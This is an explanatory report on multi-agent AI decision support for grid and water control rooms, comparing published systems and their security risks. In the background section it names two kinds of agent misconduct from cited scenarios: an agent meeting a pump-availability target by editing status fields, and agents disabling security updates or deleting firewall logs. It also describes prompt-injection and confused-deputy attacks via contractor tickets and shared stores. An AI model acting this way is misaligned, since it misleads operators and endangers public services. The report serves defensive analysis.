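# Multi-agent AI decision support in critical infrastructure: how connected agents, tools and databases create value and security risk

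## Agents, tools, databases and control rooms: the background

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and organisations that supply electricity, water, gas, transport and other essential services. Most large operators, the organisations that run these services, have a control room where staff watch the system day and night and decide what to switch, start, stop or send for repair. Software has advised these staff for decades. A newer kind is multi-agent AI decision support, in which several agents, programs built on large language models, are connected to one another and to the operator's documents, databases and simulators. The agents gather information and recommend what to do, but a person remains responsible for the decision.

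Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, found that companies often ran several agents but rarely connected them deliberately. The main exception was software development. Their consultations covered online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, so the finding applies to utilities only by analogy. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, says that agentic systems increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, but gives no count. Both can be true if organisations are adopting single agents before connecting them.

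### How a control room works

Instruments at power grid substations record voltages, power flows and the positions of circuit breakers. A SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system brings the readings to the control room. A central server typically polls the remote sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and can send new settings back, according to a 2023 guide to securing such equipment from NIST, the US standards institute. Water networks, sewage systems, pipelines and railways use the same design.

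The raw readings alone do not give an accurate picture of the grid, because instruments drift, links drop out, and meters at the two ends of a line disagree. A program called a state estimator uses a model of the network to compute the voltages and flows that best fit all the readings. If the model shows a breaker as closed when it is open, the estimate can be wrong even if every meter is right.

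Staff also need to know what would happen if something broke, and the usual test is the N-1 criterion. The European Union's regulation on running transmission systems defines it as the rule that after a contingency, such as the loss of a line, the elements still in service must cope with the new situation without breaching any security limit. An N-1 study simulates removing each element in turn and checks the rest.

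For example, two parallel lines might feed a town, each carrying 60 megawatts with a limit of 100. If one trips, the other has to carry all 120 megawatts, which is 20 over its limit. The pair therefore fails the test, although all the present readings are normal. Under the European rules, this grid is in an "alert state" unless staff have a remedy that would work, such as starting a generator in the town. The result also depends on the list of contingencies that somebody drew up beforehand, because the simulation covers only those.

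North American control rooms repeat this exercise all day. NERC, the body that writes reliability rules for the continent's grids, requires a real-time assessment at least once every 30 minutes in its *Transmission Operations* standard. *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), guidance from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies under NERC, describes this as a human assessment of results from the state estimator and contingency analysis, along with other information.

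Staff then operate equipment themselves or issue what NERC calls an Operating Instruction to a power station or distribution company. The recipient must comply unless it physically cannot, or unless compliance would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. These exceptions will block only some of the instructions that are based on mistaken conclusions, and recipients must carry out the rest.

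The software suite behind all this is called an energy management system. These systems had problems before anyone proposed adding agents. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations 2018 2020* mentions a review of 521 events involving them, which companies reported voluntarily between October 2013 and April 2019.

### Office IT, operational technology, and advice against control

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop. In a waterworks, a sensor measures the chlorine level, and a controller compares the reading with a target called the set point and opens or closes a dosing valve to correct any difference. Anyone who can change the set point can therefore change the chlorine level without direct access to the valve.

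OT increasingly runs on the same kinds of hardware and network as office IT, but NIST lists differences that matter a good deal for security:

| | Office IT | Operational technology |
|---|---|---|
| First concern | Confidentiality and integrity of data | Human safety, then the physical process |
| Delay | Often acceptable | Often unacceptable |
| Restarting a machine | Usually acceptable | May be unacceptable; outages need planning days or weeks ahead |
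| Typical lifetime | 3 to 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

An operator who learns of a weakness in OT software often cannot fix it within a week, and the equipment may be older than the type of attack that exploits it.

Engineers commonly arrange industrial and business systems in layers, known as the Purdue model, from sensors and valves at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, places language models typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. Older kinds of machine learning, such as models that predict when a bearing will fail, are typically found at the lower levels.

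A decision-support tool gives its output to a person, who decides what to do, whereas a control system sends its output to a device. CISA recommends that operators limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, and its guidance leaves people responsible for physical safety. An agent's place on the network does not determine which kind it is. For example, an agent that runs entirely on the office network but can edit the maintenance schedule may cause a crew to take a pump out of service, even though no command passes through SCADA.

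### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token given all the tokens before it. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, write the probability of a whole sequence of T tokens as

$$p(w_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

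where $w_t$ is the token at position t and $w_{<t}$ stands for everything that precedes it. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at one time.

In grid work, the quality of the output therefore depends heavily on what is in the context. The formula also doesn't require the output to obey the laws of electricity, so a line flow that the model made up looks as plausible on the screen as one that a simulator computed.

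An agent is a language model inside a software loop. Reid and colleagues divide this loop into planning, acting and observing. The surrounding software, or harness, turns the model's text into actions and their results back into text. Suppose a planner asks whether a power line can come out of service on Tuesday for repairs. The model first writes a request to look up other outages that day. The harness runs the query and adds the answer to the model's context. The model then requests a power-flow simulation with the line removed, which shows an overload on a neighbouring line. The model may now try Wednesday, or stop and report. Nobody wrote this sequence of steps in advance, and each step depends on the text accumulated so far.

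The outage database and the simulator are tools. A read tool only returns information, while a write tool changes something, such as a schedule entry or a device setting. Rojas and colleagues propose a design in which the model plans and explains, and trusted tools do all the numerical work. Their design also includes a gate, which is a check outside the model that can block a result or an action. The gate tests each figure against physical limits before staff see it.

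Agents also get text from retrieval and memory. Retrieval is a search through documents such as operating manuals or outage reports. The harness then pastes the best-matching passages into the context. Agent memory is text that the harness saves and puts back into the context later, because the model retains nothing between sessions. A false note in memory can therefore remain after the session that produced it ends.

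Developers once had to write a separate connector for nearly every pairing of agent and tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard published by the AI company Anthropic in 2024, replaces these connectors with a common format. A program called an MCP server publishes a list of its tools, with a written description of each tool and its inputs, and the harness passes the list to the model. This makes new tools quick to connect, but it also means that a tool's supplier writes some of the text the model reads.

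### Instructions and data in one stream

Most of the security problem with agents arises because instructions and data reach the model as a single stream of text. The operator's standing rules, the planner's question, a page of a manual and the simulator's output all become tokens in one sequence, written $w_{<t}$ in the formula above.

Developers insert markers to show where each part begins, and they train models to give the standing rules precedence. This helps, but training only makes a model more likely to follow those rules, and unusual text can still override them. A security engineer would want a firm barrier like the one in a conventional database, where a programmer can send the command and the user's data separately and the database will not execute the data, whatever it contains. Language models in ordinary use have no separate channel for data. The Australian Signals Directorate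 therefore warns that a web search can bring hostile instructions into the context, and that a tool with a two-way connection can send back almost any sort of instruction.

### Terms for connected systems

A water company might use three agents. The first summarises repair reports from contractors and saves the summaries in a folder. The second reads the folder and schedules the pumps. The third writes a briefing for each shift.

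This is a *multi-agent system*: two or more agents connected so that what one writes can change what another does. Sharing a file is enough to connect them, even if they never exchange messages. The folder is a *shared store*, meaning any database, file area or memory that several agents read and at least one agent or outsider can write to. *Delegation* means passing a task, and the authority to carry it out, to another agent. For example, when the shift supervisor asks the briefing agent which pumps are free, that agent delegates by passing the question to the scheduling agent with permission to query the asset database.

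The company's *attack surface* is the set of points at which an outsider can put data in, take data out or trigger an action. It now includes the form contractors use for their reports. If a contractor types "list pump 4 as available" and the first agent follows the line as an order instead of summarising it, that is *prompt injection*, text in an agent's input that the model follows as an instruction although its user never gave it. The contractor has no right to change the pump schedule, but the scheduling agent does. If the planted line leads that agent to change the schedule, the agent has become a *confused deputy*, a component with high privileges that someone without those privileges induces to use them on their behalf.

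A *cascade* is a failure in one component that causes failures in the components that depend on it. In a NIST example that involves no AI, a power grid's microwave communications fail, and the loss of monitoring and control forces a large generating unit offline. A substation then loses power, the imbalance spreads into a wide blackout, and water treatment works stop without electricity.

In a *common-cause failure*, components that were assumed to be independent fail together because they share a dependency. A standard example is two pumps that back each other up but draw power from the same substation. The European Union's grid rules use the term "exceptional contingency" for several contingencies with a common cause occurring at once. Agents are also prone to common-cause failure. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can start many agents from one specification, and a flaw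 in that specification then appears identically in all of them.

### Three sources of trouble

Suppose the morning briefing lists pump 4 as available when it is in pieces in the workshop. This error could have happened in three quite different ways.

Wrong information may be accidental. A contractor may have typed 4 instead of 14, or the model may have misread a table or produced a plausible status for a pump on which it had no data. Such errors happen during ordinary operation, so an operator can estimate how often they occur by testing the system on ordinary cases.

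An outside attacker may have planted the line in the repair report. An error rate from ordinary testing is a poor measure of this risk, because an attacker looks for the one input in ten thousand on which the system fails and then uses it every time.

Or an agent may have exceeded its task. The company told the scheduling agent to keep the number of unavailable pumps below a target, and the agent met the target by editing the status field. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a similar example, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. In such cases there is no intruder and every login is genuine, so the damage an agent can do depends on how much the operator allowed it to change.

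The sources can combine, as in another of the Directorate's scenarios, where a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both. The request to clean up the logs would have failed if the agent had been unable to delete them.

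## How a multi-agent decision-support tool works in practice

Much of the labour in a grid study goes into moving data between existing programs. An engineer sets up a case, runs a simulator, reads the results, changes an assumption and runs it again. In *Automate Grid Planning with Agentic AI*, a presentation from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, Gao, Xavier and Qiu (2026) say that each step is well defined and that the bottleneck is putting the steps together. They leave the calculations to established simulators and have an agent do the routine work of connecting the steps. Other laboratories and at least one grid operator divide the work the same way. Their designs differ in how results pass between parts and in what checks those results on the way.

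### One request at the French grid operator

RTE operates France's high-voltage grid. Its ten-year development plan combines 18 sets of assumptions about production and consumption, and studies on that scale are hard to run by hand. Picault and Goubet (2026) propose in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* that a planning agent and one or more executor agents run the studies while engineers supervise. So far they have built pypowsybl-mcp, an MCP server that lets agents use pypowsybl, an open-source simulator that RTE already uses internally.

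In one example request, the user asks for an N-1 analysis of disconnecting line 171 in the IEEE 118-bus system and a summary of any limits this would breach. The IEEE system is a public test grid with 118 buses, the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet.

The planning agent receives the request along with a description of the available tools and what each executor can do. It breaks the request into steps that each correspond to a tool. The engineer reads this plan and approves or corrects it before the simulations start, when a mistake such as naming the wrong line is easiest to fix.

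An executor agent then works through the steps by calling tools on the server, which has 34. Three load and export network files, and 16 inspect or change the network. Four run load flows, which calculate the voltages and flows for a given pattern of generation and demand. Two handle N-1 security analysis, six measure how strongly one quantity responds to a change in another, and two draw diagrams. The last exports the study as a Python script, so an engineer can rerun it without a language model. Picault and Goubet built the tools around engineers' tasks because models have trouble choosing from a long list of low-level functions. For line 171, the executor loads the network, defines the outage as a contingency, runs the analysis and fetches the results.

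Later calls in a study depend on what earlier ones did, but most MCP servers handle each call independently. RTE's server therefore keeps the network model in memory under a session number, so that later calls in that session work on the same model. Tools that change the network change only this model, not real equipment. These changes persist, so if an executor raises the demand at one bus to test a scenario and leaves it raised, the next study in the session starts from the wrong network.

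The volume of results was another difficulty. The test grid has 186 lines and transformers. A full N-1 study removes them one at a time, and each run gives 118 voltages and 185 loadings, so even this small network produces more than 56,000 figures. That is too much text for a model to use efficiently. The server therefore shortens the results before passing them to the model, by grouping figures and removing limit violations that its rules class as non-binding. The agent can still request the details page by page, but it may not do so if the shortened results give no sign of a problem. A poor filtering rule could therefore hide a problem from both the agent and the engineer who reads its summary.

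The engineer sees both the original plan and the executor's summary, and the system asks for approval again when the study moves into a new round of actions. Picault and Goubet treat this supervision as a design requirement, partly because of European Union rules on human oversight. They also want the list of tools to depend on the user's role, so that someone in grid operations could not access the tools planners use to change the network's structure. They suggest that the server could generate each user's tool list on demand.

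In their preliminary tests, the agent completed a multi-step N-1 analysis on IEEE test systems and on full-size models of RTE's grid. This shows that the parts work together, including on large networks, where many academic systems remain untested. The tests don't show how often the agent gets a study right, and quantitative benchmarks are still to come. RTE plans to test the tools alone first, then agents using the tools, and finally the whole system with early adopters among its staff. This order should let RTE distinguish a faulty tool from a sound tool that the agent used badly.

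### How other designs divide the work

Three academic systems have detailed published descriptions: GridMind from Argonne (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), X-GridAgent from Texas A&M University (Wen and Chen, 2025) and PowerDAG from the University of Vermont (Badmus and Pandey, 2026). A fourth system, eGridGPT, comes from the US national laboratory NLR, formerly called NREL.

| Design | Division of labour | What passes between the parts | What checks the work |
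|---|---|---|---|
| GridMind | A planner, a coordinator, and specialist agents for cost optimisation and N-1 studies | Structured records with fixed fields | Automatic validation of simulator results |
| X-GridAgent | Planning, coordination and action layers using eight MCP servers | Summaries written by a language model | A language model reviews each task |
| PowerDAG | One agent and a rule-based supervisor | Tool results and corrections | The supervisor blocks calls made in the wrong order |
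| eGridGPT | A model suggests decisions and a simulator tests them | Suggestions and simulation results | Simulation, then human review |

GridMind's agents share a record of the session. When the optimisation agent finds the cheapest set of generator outputs that respects the grid's limits, it stores the cost, voltages and line loadings in named fields. Every later change to the network goes into a log. Before the N-1 agent reuses a stored solution, it checks the log for network changes since that solution and solves the case again if necessary. This addresses the problem of leftover changes in a session.

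Jin and colleagues tested the system with six language models, all of which had a 100% success rate in optimising the 118-bus case. They then asked each model for the five most critical lines, meaning those whose loss would do most harm. Five models gave the same list and a maximum overload of 137%. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, gave a list that differed by one line and a maximum overload of 165%. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer for this task, but suggest that GPT-5 Mini may have found stress that the other five missed. Its result could also be a false alarm. All six models used the same simulator, but each chose which results to compare and how to rank them, so a reliable simulator does not guarantee a correct answer.

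A sample session in the same paper shows a different weakness. The simulator reported that it had found a solution, but total demand was 4,242 megawatts and total generation only 3,868. Generation has to cover demand plus losses, so the figures could not both describe a working grid. GridMind's validation software scored the solution 7.2 out of 10, and the agent presented it to the user with a warning about the gap and some possible explanations. The warning was useful, but it came from the language model, and nothing outside the model stopped the result from reaching the user.

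X-GridAgent passes information between tasks in a looser form, as text summaries. In one example, a user asks for the three most heavily loaded lines in the 118-bus grid and an N-1 analysis of those lines. The planning layer turns this into three tasks: run a power flow, pick out the three lines, and simulate the loss of each. After each task, a language model summarises the result, and the coordination layer adds the summary to a short-term memory that the next task receives. The system is flexible because any task can read the result of any earlier one. However, if the second summary names a wrong line, the simulator will analyse that line correctly and return a valid result for a line that isn't among the three most heavily loaded.

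In the action layer's review step, the model judges whether the task is complete and chooses another tool if it is not. One of the eight servers can edit the network model, and all eight can save it. Wen and Chen conclude from tests on various queries and grids that the system is effective and reliable.

PowerDAG has a single agent, so it is not strictly a multi-agent system, but it has the most thorough published measurements of the four. It works on distribution grids, the lower-voltage networks that deliver power to homes and businesses. It grew out of an earlier system, PowerChain. According to Badmus in *PowerChain to PowerDAG*, PowerChain showed that language models could turn a request into a workflow of tool calls. PowerDAG adds a better way to find relevant examples by experts and a supervisor that checks each call before it runs.

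Badmus and Pandey added the supervisor because tools can fail silently. Suppose an agent forgets to update the network and goes straight to the power-flow solver. The solver runs on the old network and reports success, and the agent carries on with wrong numbers. The supervisor is a gate that prevents this with a list of prerequisites. It lets the agent call tool $n$ at step $k$ only if

$$\mathcal{N}^{\text{req}}(n) \subseteq \mathcal{N}^{\text{exec}}_k$$

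where $\mathcal{N}^{\text{req}}(n)$ is the set of tools that must run before $n$, and $\mathcal{N}^{\text{exec}}_k$ is the set that has already run. If a prerequisite is missing, the supervisor blocks the call and tells the agent what to do first.

Badmus and Pandey tested 150 requests on four real distribution networks in Vermont, with 108 tools available. They ran each request with every combination of ten language models and six agent designs, for a total of 9,000 runs. PowerDAG succeeded on 98.0% of requests with GPT-5.5, 92.7% with Qwen3.6-27B, which a utility could run on its own computers, and 12.7% with the very small Llama 3.2-3B. With every model, its success rate was 2 to about 21 percentage points higher than that of the best of the other five designs, which included a version of PowerChain without the supervisor. The supervisor issued at least one correction in 78.8% of PowerDAG's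 runs, so out-of-order calls are evidently common.

The 98% figure is the share of runs in which the agent made the same tool calls as an expert, with compatible inputs and in a valid order. The requests were new to the agent, but they came from the same ten kinds of task as its examples and used the same four networks. The score did not depend on whether the network data were true. The ordering rule, as Badmus and Pandey define it, also misses outdated results, because a tool that has run once always counts as having run. If an agent solves the power flow, then changes a load and reads the voltages without solving again, the voltages are out of date but the run can still pass.

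Other researchers describe eGridGPT in much less detail. Gao and colleagues, who offer a competing approach, say it suggests decisions to control-room staff and validates them in simulation, but they class it as a "black box". Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), who built an assistant for the Greek grid with its own approval layer, give a more detailed comparison in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*. Based on published descriptions, they credit eGridGPT with simulation checks and a procedure for human validation, but they found no mechanism to block an action while the system is running and no step where a person must approve before it continues. Neither account gives a success rate. Mylonas and colleagues also found no such blocking checks in the publications on GridMind and X-GridAgent, which is consistent with the sample session in which GridMind's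 impossible power balance reached the user.

### Prototypes, pilots and operational use

Most of these systems are research prototypes. Jin and colleagues call GridMind an early prototype. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) presents a similar system, AgentiGrid, as a research platform, and its preliminary experiments all used a single 200-bus case. RTE's server is closer to practical use because RTE, a grid operator, built it around a simulator that its own engineers use, but Picault and Goubet describe it as a testbed.

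Researchers have also begun connecting agents to commercial simulators. In *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies*, Etingov and Biswas (2026) connected agents and subagents to PSS®E, Siemens software for transmission planning studies. They built one version on OpenAI's toolkit for agents and another on Anthropic's Claude Code, and both completed a set of representative studies. The researchers judged the agents by whether they finished the task, how accurate their output was and how often an expert had to step in. The studies used public data, however, whereas a utility's own network models are usually confidential and less tidy.

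*Grid-Mind* (2026), a different system from *GridMind*, is an agent that assesses what would happen if a new generator or large load connected to the grid. Its list of conditions for use at a utility is a fair summary of what the prototypes need before they can be used in a control room. Sensitive grid models must stay on the utility's own infrastructure, regulators must accept decisions made with AI assistance, the agent must work with the existing energy management and SCADA systems, and someone must monitor whether the agent is working properly. Evidence of benefit is also limited. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the field still needs a fair test of agents against experts, and without one, claims about saved time rest mostly on demonstrations.

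The clearest example of a pilot is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which balances supply and demand for about 80% of the state. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write on CAISO's behalf that it is working with the software company OATI on a pilot to help manage and coordinate requests for planned maintenance. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) dates the announcement to July of that year.

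Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that OATI trained the underlying models on CAISO's past outage records, internal dictionaries and operating procedures, then wrote artificial test cases. In July, CAISO's staff were testing four agents one at a time and hoped to have the pilot integrated by December. The agents' jobs include extracting key information, validating outage records and drafting reports, according to OATI's own *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*.

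Testing agents individually is a sensible start because it shows which one made a mistake. But it can't reveal errors that occur only when one agent uses another's output, such as when a drafting agent restates a tentative extraction as certain. These accounts date from the testing stage, so they describe CAISO's plans for the combined system, not its performance.

None of these sources documents a multi-agent system in routine operational use in a control room. The examples all come from electricity, so they provide little evidence about adoption at water utilities, nuclear plants or railways. Mylonas and colleagues do cite a nuclear case, NRT-Bench, but it is a laboratory test in which researchers attack language models that operate a simulated plant.

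Reid and colleagues, who did not consult utilities, similarly found in August 2026 that firms rarely coordinate agents deliberately. They report that when a customer-facing system has several agents, a router usually passes the query and its full original context to one specialist, and often only one agent is active at a time. This leaves little room for misunderstandings between agents. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen firms deliberately link agents across several business functions, though they expect efficiency gains from doing so.

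They also noticed that staff members' separate assistants can interact unintentionally through shared documents, calendars and code. A utility could therefore end up with a multi-agent system without designing one, for example if an engineer's assistant and a maintenance planner's assistant both edit the same outage calendar.

### The maintenance-outage example

A hypothetical system similar to these designs makes it easier to trace how errors and attacks spread from one part to another. In this example, a grid operator uses five agents to help answer the routine question of whether a line may be taken out of service for maintenance.

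| Part | Role | Exchanges messages with | Other access |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Planner | D, G and C; sends its conclusion to R | Reads and writes S |
| D | Document agent | P | Reads contractors' tickets and supplier bulletins; reads and writes S |
| G | Grid-study agent | P | Runs the simulator; reads M; reads and writes S |
| C | Checker | P | Reads M; reads and writes S |
| R | Reporting agent | Receives P's conclusion | Drafts work orders for human approval; reads and writes S |
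| M | Network database | – | Read by G and C |
| S | Free-text case file | – | Read and written by all five agents |

Suppose a contractor submits a ticket asking for a line to be switched off on Tuesday so a crew can replace insulators. A member of staff passes the request to P. P queries D about the scope of the work, how long it will take, and any supplier bulletins on the equipment. D reads the documents, replies to P, and saves a note in S to give the other agents the background.

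P then sends G a request to check whether the grid can operate without the line. G reads the network's state and equipment limits from M and removes the line from the simulation. It must check that everything stays within limits, then run an N-1 study on the remaining network, because another element could fail while the crew is working. The N-1 study would take 185 further simulations on the 118-bus test grid. G sends P a short summary of the results and adds its assumptions to S.

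P passes the result to C, which compares it with the data in M. C might confirm that G removed the right line and applied the right limits. If the result passes this check, P sends its conclusion to R. R drafts a work order that names the line, the hours and any conditions, such as keeping a nearby generator running. A person then approves, changes or rejects the draft.

The parts resemble those in the documented systems. P and G correspond to RTE's planning and executor agents, and D and R do similar jobs to the ones OATI lists for its California agents. S works much like X-GridAgent's short-term memory, except that all five agents can write to it directly. GridMind's structured records would be a stricter alternative. C is a language model like the others, so unlike PowerDAG's supervisor it cannot block a step, and P could in principle continue despite C's objections.

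None of the five agents can operate a breaker, and the system's only external output is a draft. R writes it from P's conclusion and whatever the agents have put in S, without access to M, the simulator, or the contractor's original ticket. The person who approves the work order starts from this draft.

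## How each connection adds value and attack surface

Each connection in the maintenance-outage example has a purpose, but it can also give errors and attackers another route. Before adding another, an operator has to estimate how much value and exposure it will add, and these can grow at very different rates.

### What a common protocol saves

Suppose an operator has n agents and m tools and wants every agent to be able to use every tool. Connecting each pair separately would take up to n × m custom connectors. With a common protocol such as MCP, each agent and each tool needs only one adapter, so the total is about n + m. Five agents and three tools would need 15 connectors or 8 adapters, while 20 agents and 30 tools would need 600 connectors or 50 adapters.

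Both formulas assume that every agent should reach every tool, which few systems need. In the example, only R needs the tool that drafts work orders. But once the eight adapters exist, an administrator can connect any of the 15 pairs by changing a setting. When each connector took programming work, someone had to decide that it was worth the effort. A common protocol removes most of that work, which had also happened to discourage connections that nobody needed.

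### Metcalfe's law and its critics

The best-known rule for the value of connections is Metcalfe's law, named after the network engineer Bob Metcalfe. It values a network of N members at

$$V = A N^2$$

where A is a constant. The reasoning is that N members can form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, a number that grows roughly with the square of N. Doubling the membership should therefore quadruple the value.

Odlyzko and Tilly (2005), in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law*, argue that the law significantly overestimates a network's value, mainly because it treats all connections as equally valuable. They propose N log N instead. The Kurzweil Library's *Researchers* (2005) gives their example of two networks with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) members each. With base-2 logarithms, the networks are worth 2N × 20 apart and 2N × 21 together, so merging them adds only 5% to their value, compared with the 100% that Metcalfe's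 law predicts.

Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly (2006) point out in *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* that using the law to justify the dot-com rush for growth also relied on a hidden assumption that costs would rise only in proportion to membership. Metcalfe replied in *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks* that nobody, including his critics, had tried to estimate A, the law's constant of proportionality, or fit the curve to real networks. He thought the law applied mostly to smaller networks approaching critical mass.

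Both rules were derived for communication networks, whose members have their own reasons to contact one another. The agents in a decision-support tool all work on the same question, so a sixth agent is worth having only if it makes the answer better, faster or safer. For five agents, the two rules give 25 and about 12, in undefined units. The objection about unequal connections also applies to agents, and researchers have tested whether extra agents improve results enough to justify adding them.

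### Experiments on adding agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations, each combining one of nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with a set of tasks and an arrangement of agents. One arrangement was a single agent. In the other four, several agents worked independently, reported to a central coordinator, debated with one another, or reported to a coordinator while also having some direct discussion. The researchers gave teams and single agents the same total number of iterations, so the agents in a team had to share theirs.

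| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change across all the teams was −0.3%, so the kind of task mattered far more than the presence of extra agents. In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news and a third assessed the effect on operations. The Minecraft tasks did not divide as naturally. A single agent could look up the recipe, move the stone and craft a wall in three steps. A coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the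 lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

In an outage study, agents could read tickets, bulletins and old outage reports in parallel, but the N-1 study can't start until an agent has identified the right line.

Costs did not stay proportional to the number of agents. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns of reasoning and response, a centrally coordinated team 27.7, and the combined arrangement 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted the turns to the number of agents, n, as

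$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

On this curve, going from five agents to ten roughly triples the turns, so turns grow faster than the number of agents. The curve is fitted to averages over a few arrangements, so it is a poor guide to any particular design.

Teams also seemed to lose more efficiency on tasks with many tools, though this pattern weakened when the analysis accounted for correlation between results from the same task set. The largest toolset tested had 16 tools. RTE's server offers 34 and PowerDAG had 108, so these grid systems are outside the tested range.

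Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in each run, not the increase in wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. The amplification factor had no significant effect on performance after the researchers accounted for other features of the teams. The 17.2 figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a utility's system will give bad advice.

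### A rule of thumb and a test of it

Kim and colleagues also derived a rule that adding agents tends to help when a single agent succeeds on fewer than about 45% of tasks and to hurt when it succeeds on more. The rule correctly predicted whether adding agents would help or hurt in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. However, each combination had only 20 tasks, and the statistical term behind the threshold did not hold up in the stricter analysis.

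In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Their multi-agent team had an orchestrator that planned and talked to the customer, a database agent that made all the tool calls, and an adviser on company policy. These conversations are closer to decision support than the earlier tasks because a person supplies information bit by bit and the agents can change records.

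In the main experiment, the team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed basic checks, and tied in the other. The average loss across the 12 combinations in the main analysis was 28 percentage points. In two combinations the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that a team would help, but the team did 13 and 22 points worse. Much of the loss came from agents using up their token budget. When Yang and Shi removed the limit, the team matched the single agent in one of these two combinations, using 5.5 times as many tokens, and was still 10 points worse in the other.

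The policy adviser did not measurably reduce wrongful database changes either. The team made them in 43 of 1,950 conversations and the single agent in 55, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results probably overstate how much teamwork hurts performance in general. The orchestrator had no access to the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent carried out only 25% of its write orders exactly as issued, well below the 90% minimum Yang and Shi had set in advance. Giving the orchestrator the tool descriptions raised the figure to 72% in a small trial, but they did not repeat the full experiment. RTE's planning agent receives such descriptions, so it avoids this particular flaw. With a different model playing the customer, the team gained 10 points in the combination that had been a tie.

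### What the comparison leaves out

A team of agents makes more calls to a language model than a single agent does, and extra calls can help even if the agents never communicate. For example, an operator could run one model five times and take the majority answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined nine published studies to separate the effect of extra calls from that of communication. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat one run of a single model, the team lost its advantage against repeated runs. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than repeated runs or single systems with a matched budget.

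One of those studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows that whether debate looks useful depends on the baseline. Five agents debating scored 71.5%, better than a single run (67.0%) but worse than a simple vote among five answers (74.7%). The audit also draws on the experiments by Kim and colleagues, so it is partly a re-analysis of the same evidence.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason for such results. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context, and M the messages that agents write from that context. Then

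$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In the outage example, G's short summary cannot contain more information about the grid than the simulator's full results. Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams equal budgets of reasoning tokens on questions that require several linked facts. The single agent was the best, or statistically level with the best, at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

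The inequality assumes that the single agent can use everything in its context. Language models often use long or cluttered contexts poorly, so a team of agents that filters and organises the material could do better in those cases. An N-1 study that produces 56,000 figures would be one such case, although RTE dealt with that problem by shortening the results on its server, without another agent.

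The performance and cost of a multi-agent team also depend on its design. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that automatically generated teams performed worse than repeated runs of a single model and cost up to ten times as much. Teams designed by experts performed better than the generated ones and were more cost-efficient.

None of these experiments involved a control room, so they can't settle whether the five agents in the outage example would outperform one. They do show that the larger system needs to be justified, and an operator should compare it with a single agent that has the same tools and budget. Separate agents may also have a benefit that the experiments didn't measure. A single agent with every tool would read contractors' tickets and also be able to draft work orders. Splitting the job can keep ticket reading separate from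 work-order drafting, provided that the connections between agents don't recombine them.

### Measuring the attack surface

Security researchers had a way to measure exposure long before language-model agents existed. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007), in *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*, count three kinds of resources that an attacker can use:

- Methods are the system's entry and exit points, the pieces of code that take data in or send it out.
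- Channels are the connections an attacker uses to reach the system.
- Data items are things that persist, such as files and database records. An attacker can write to one today and the system may read it next week.

Some of these resources count more than others because they allow more damage or take less effort to exploit. Manadhata and colleagues treat a larger attack surface as a sign of a less secure system. The journal article *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) develops the approach further.

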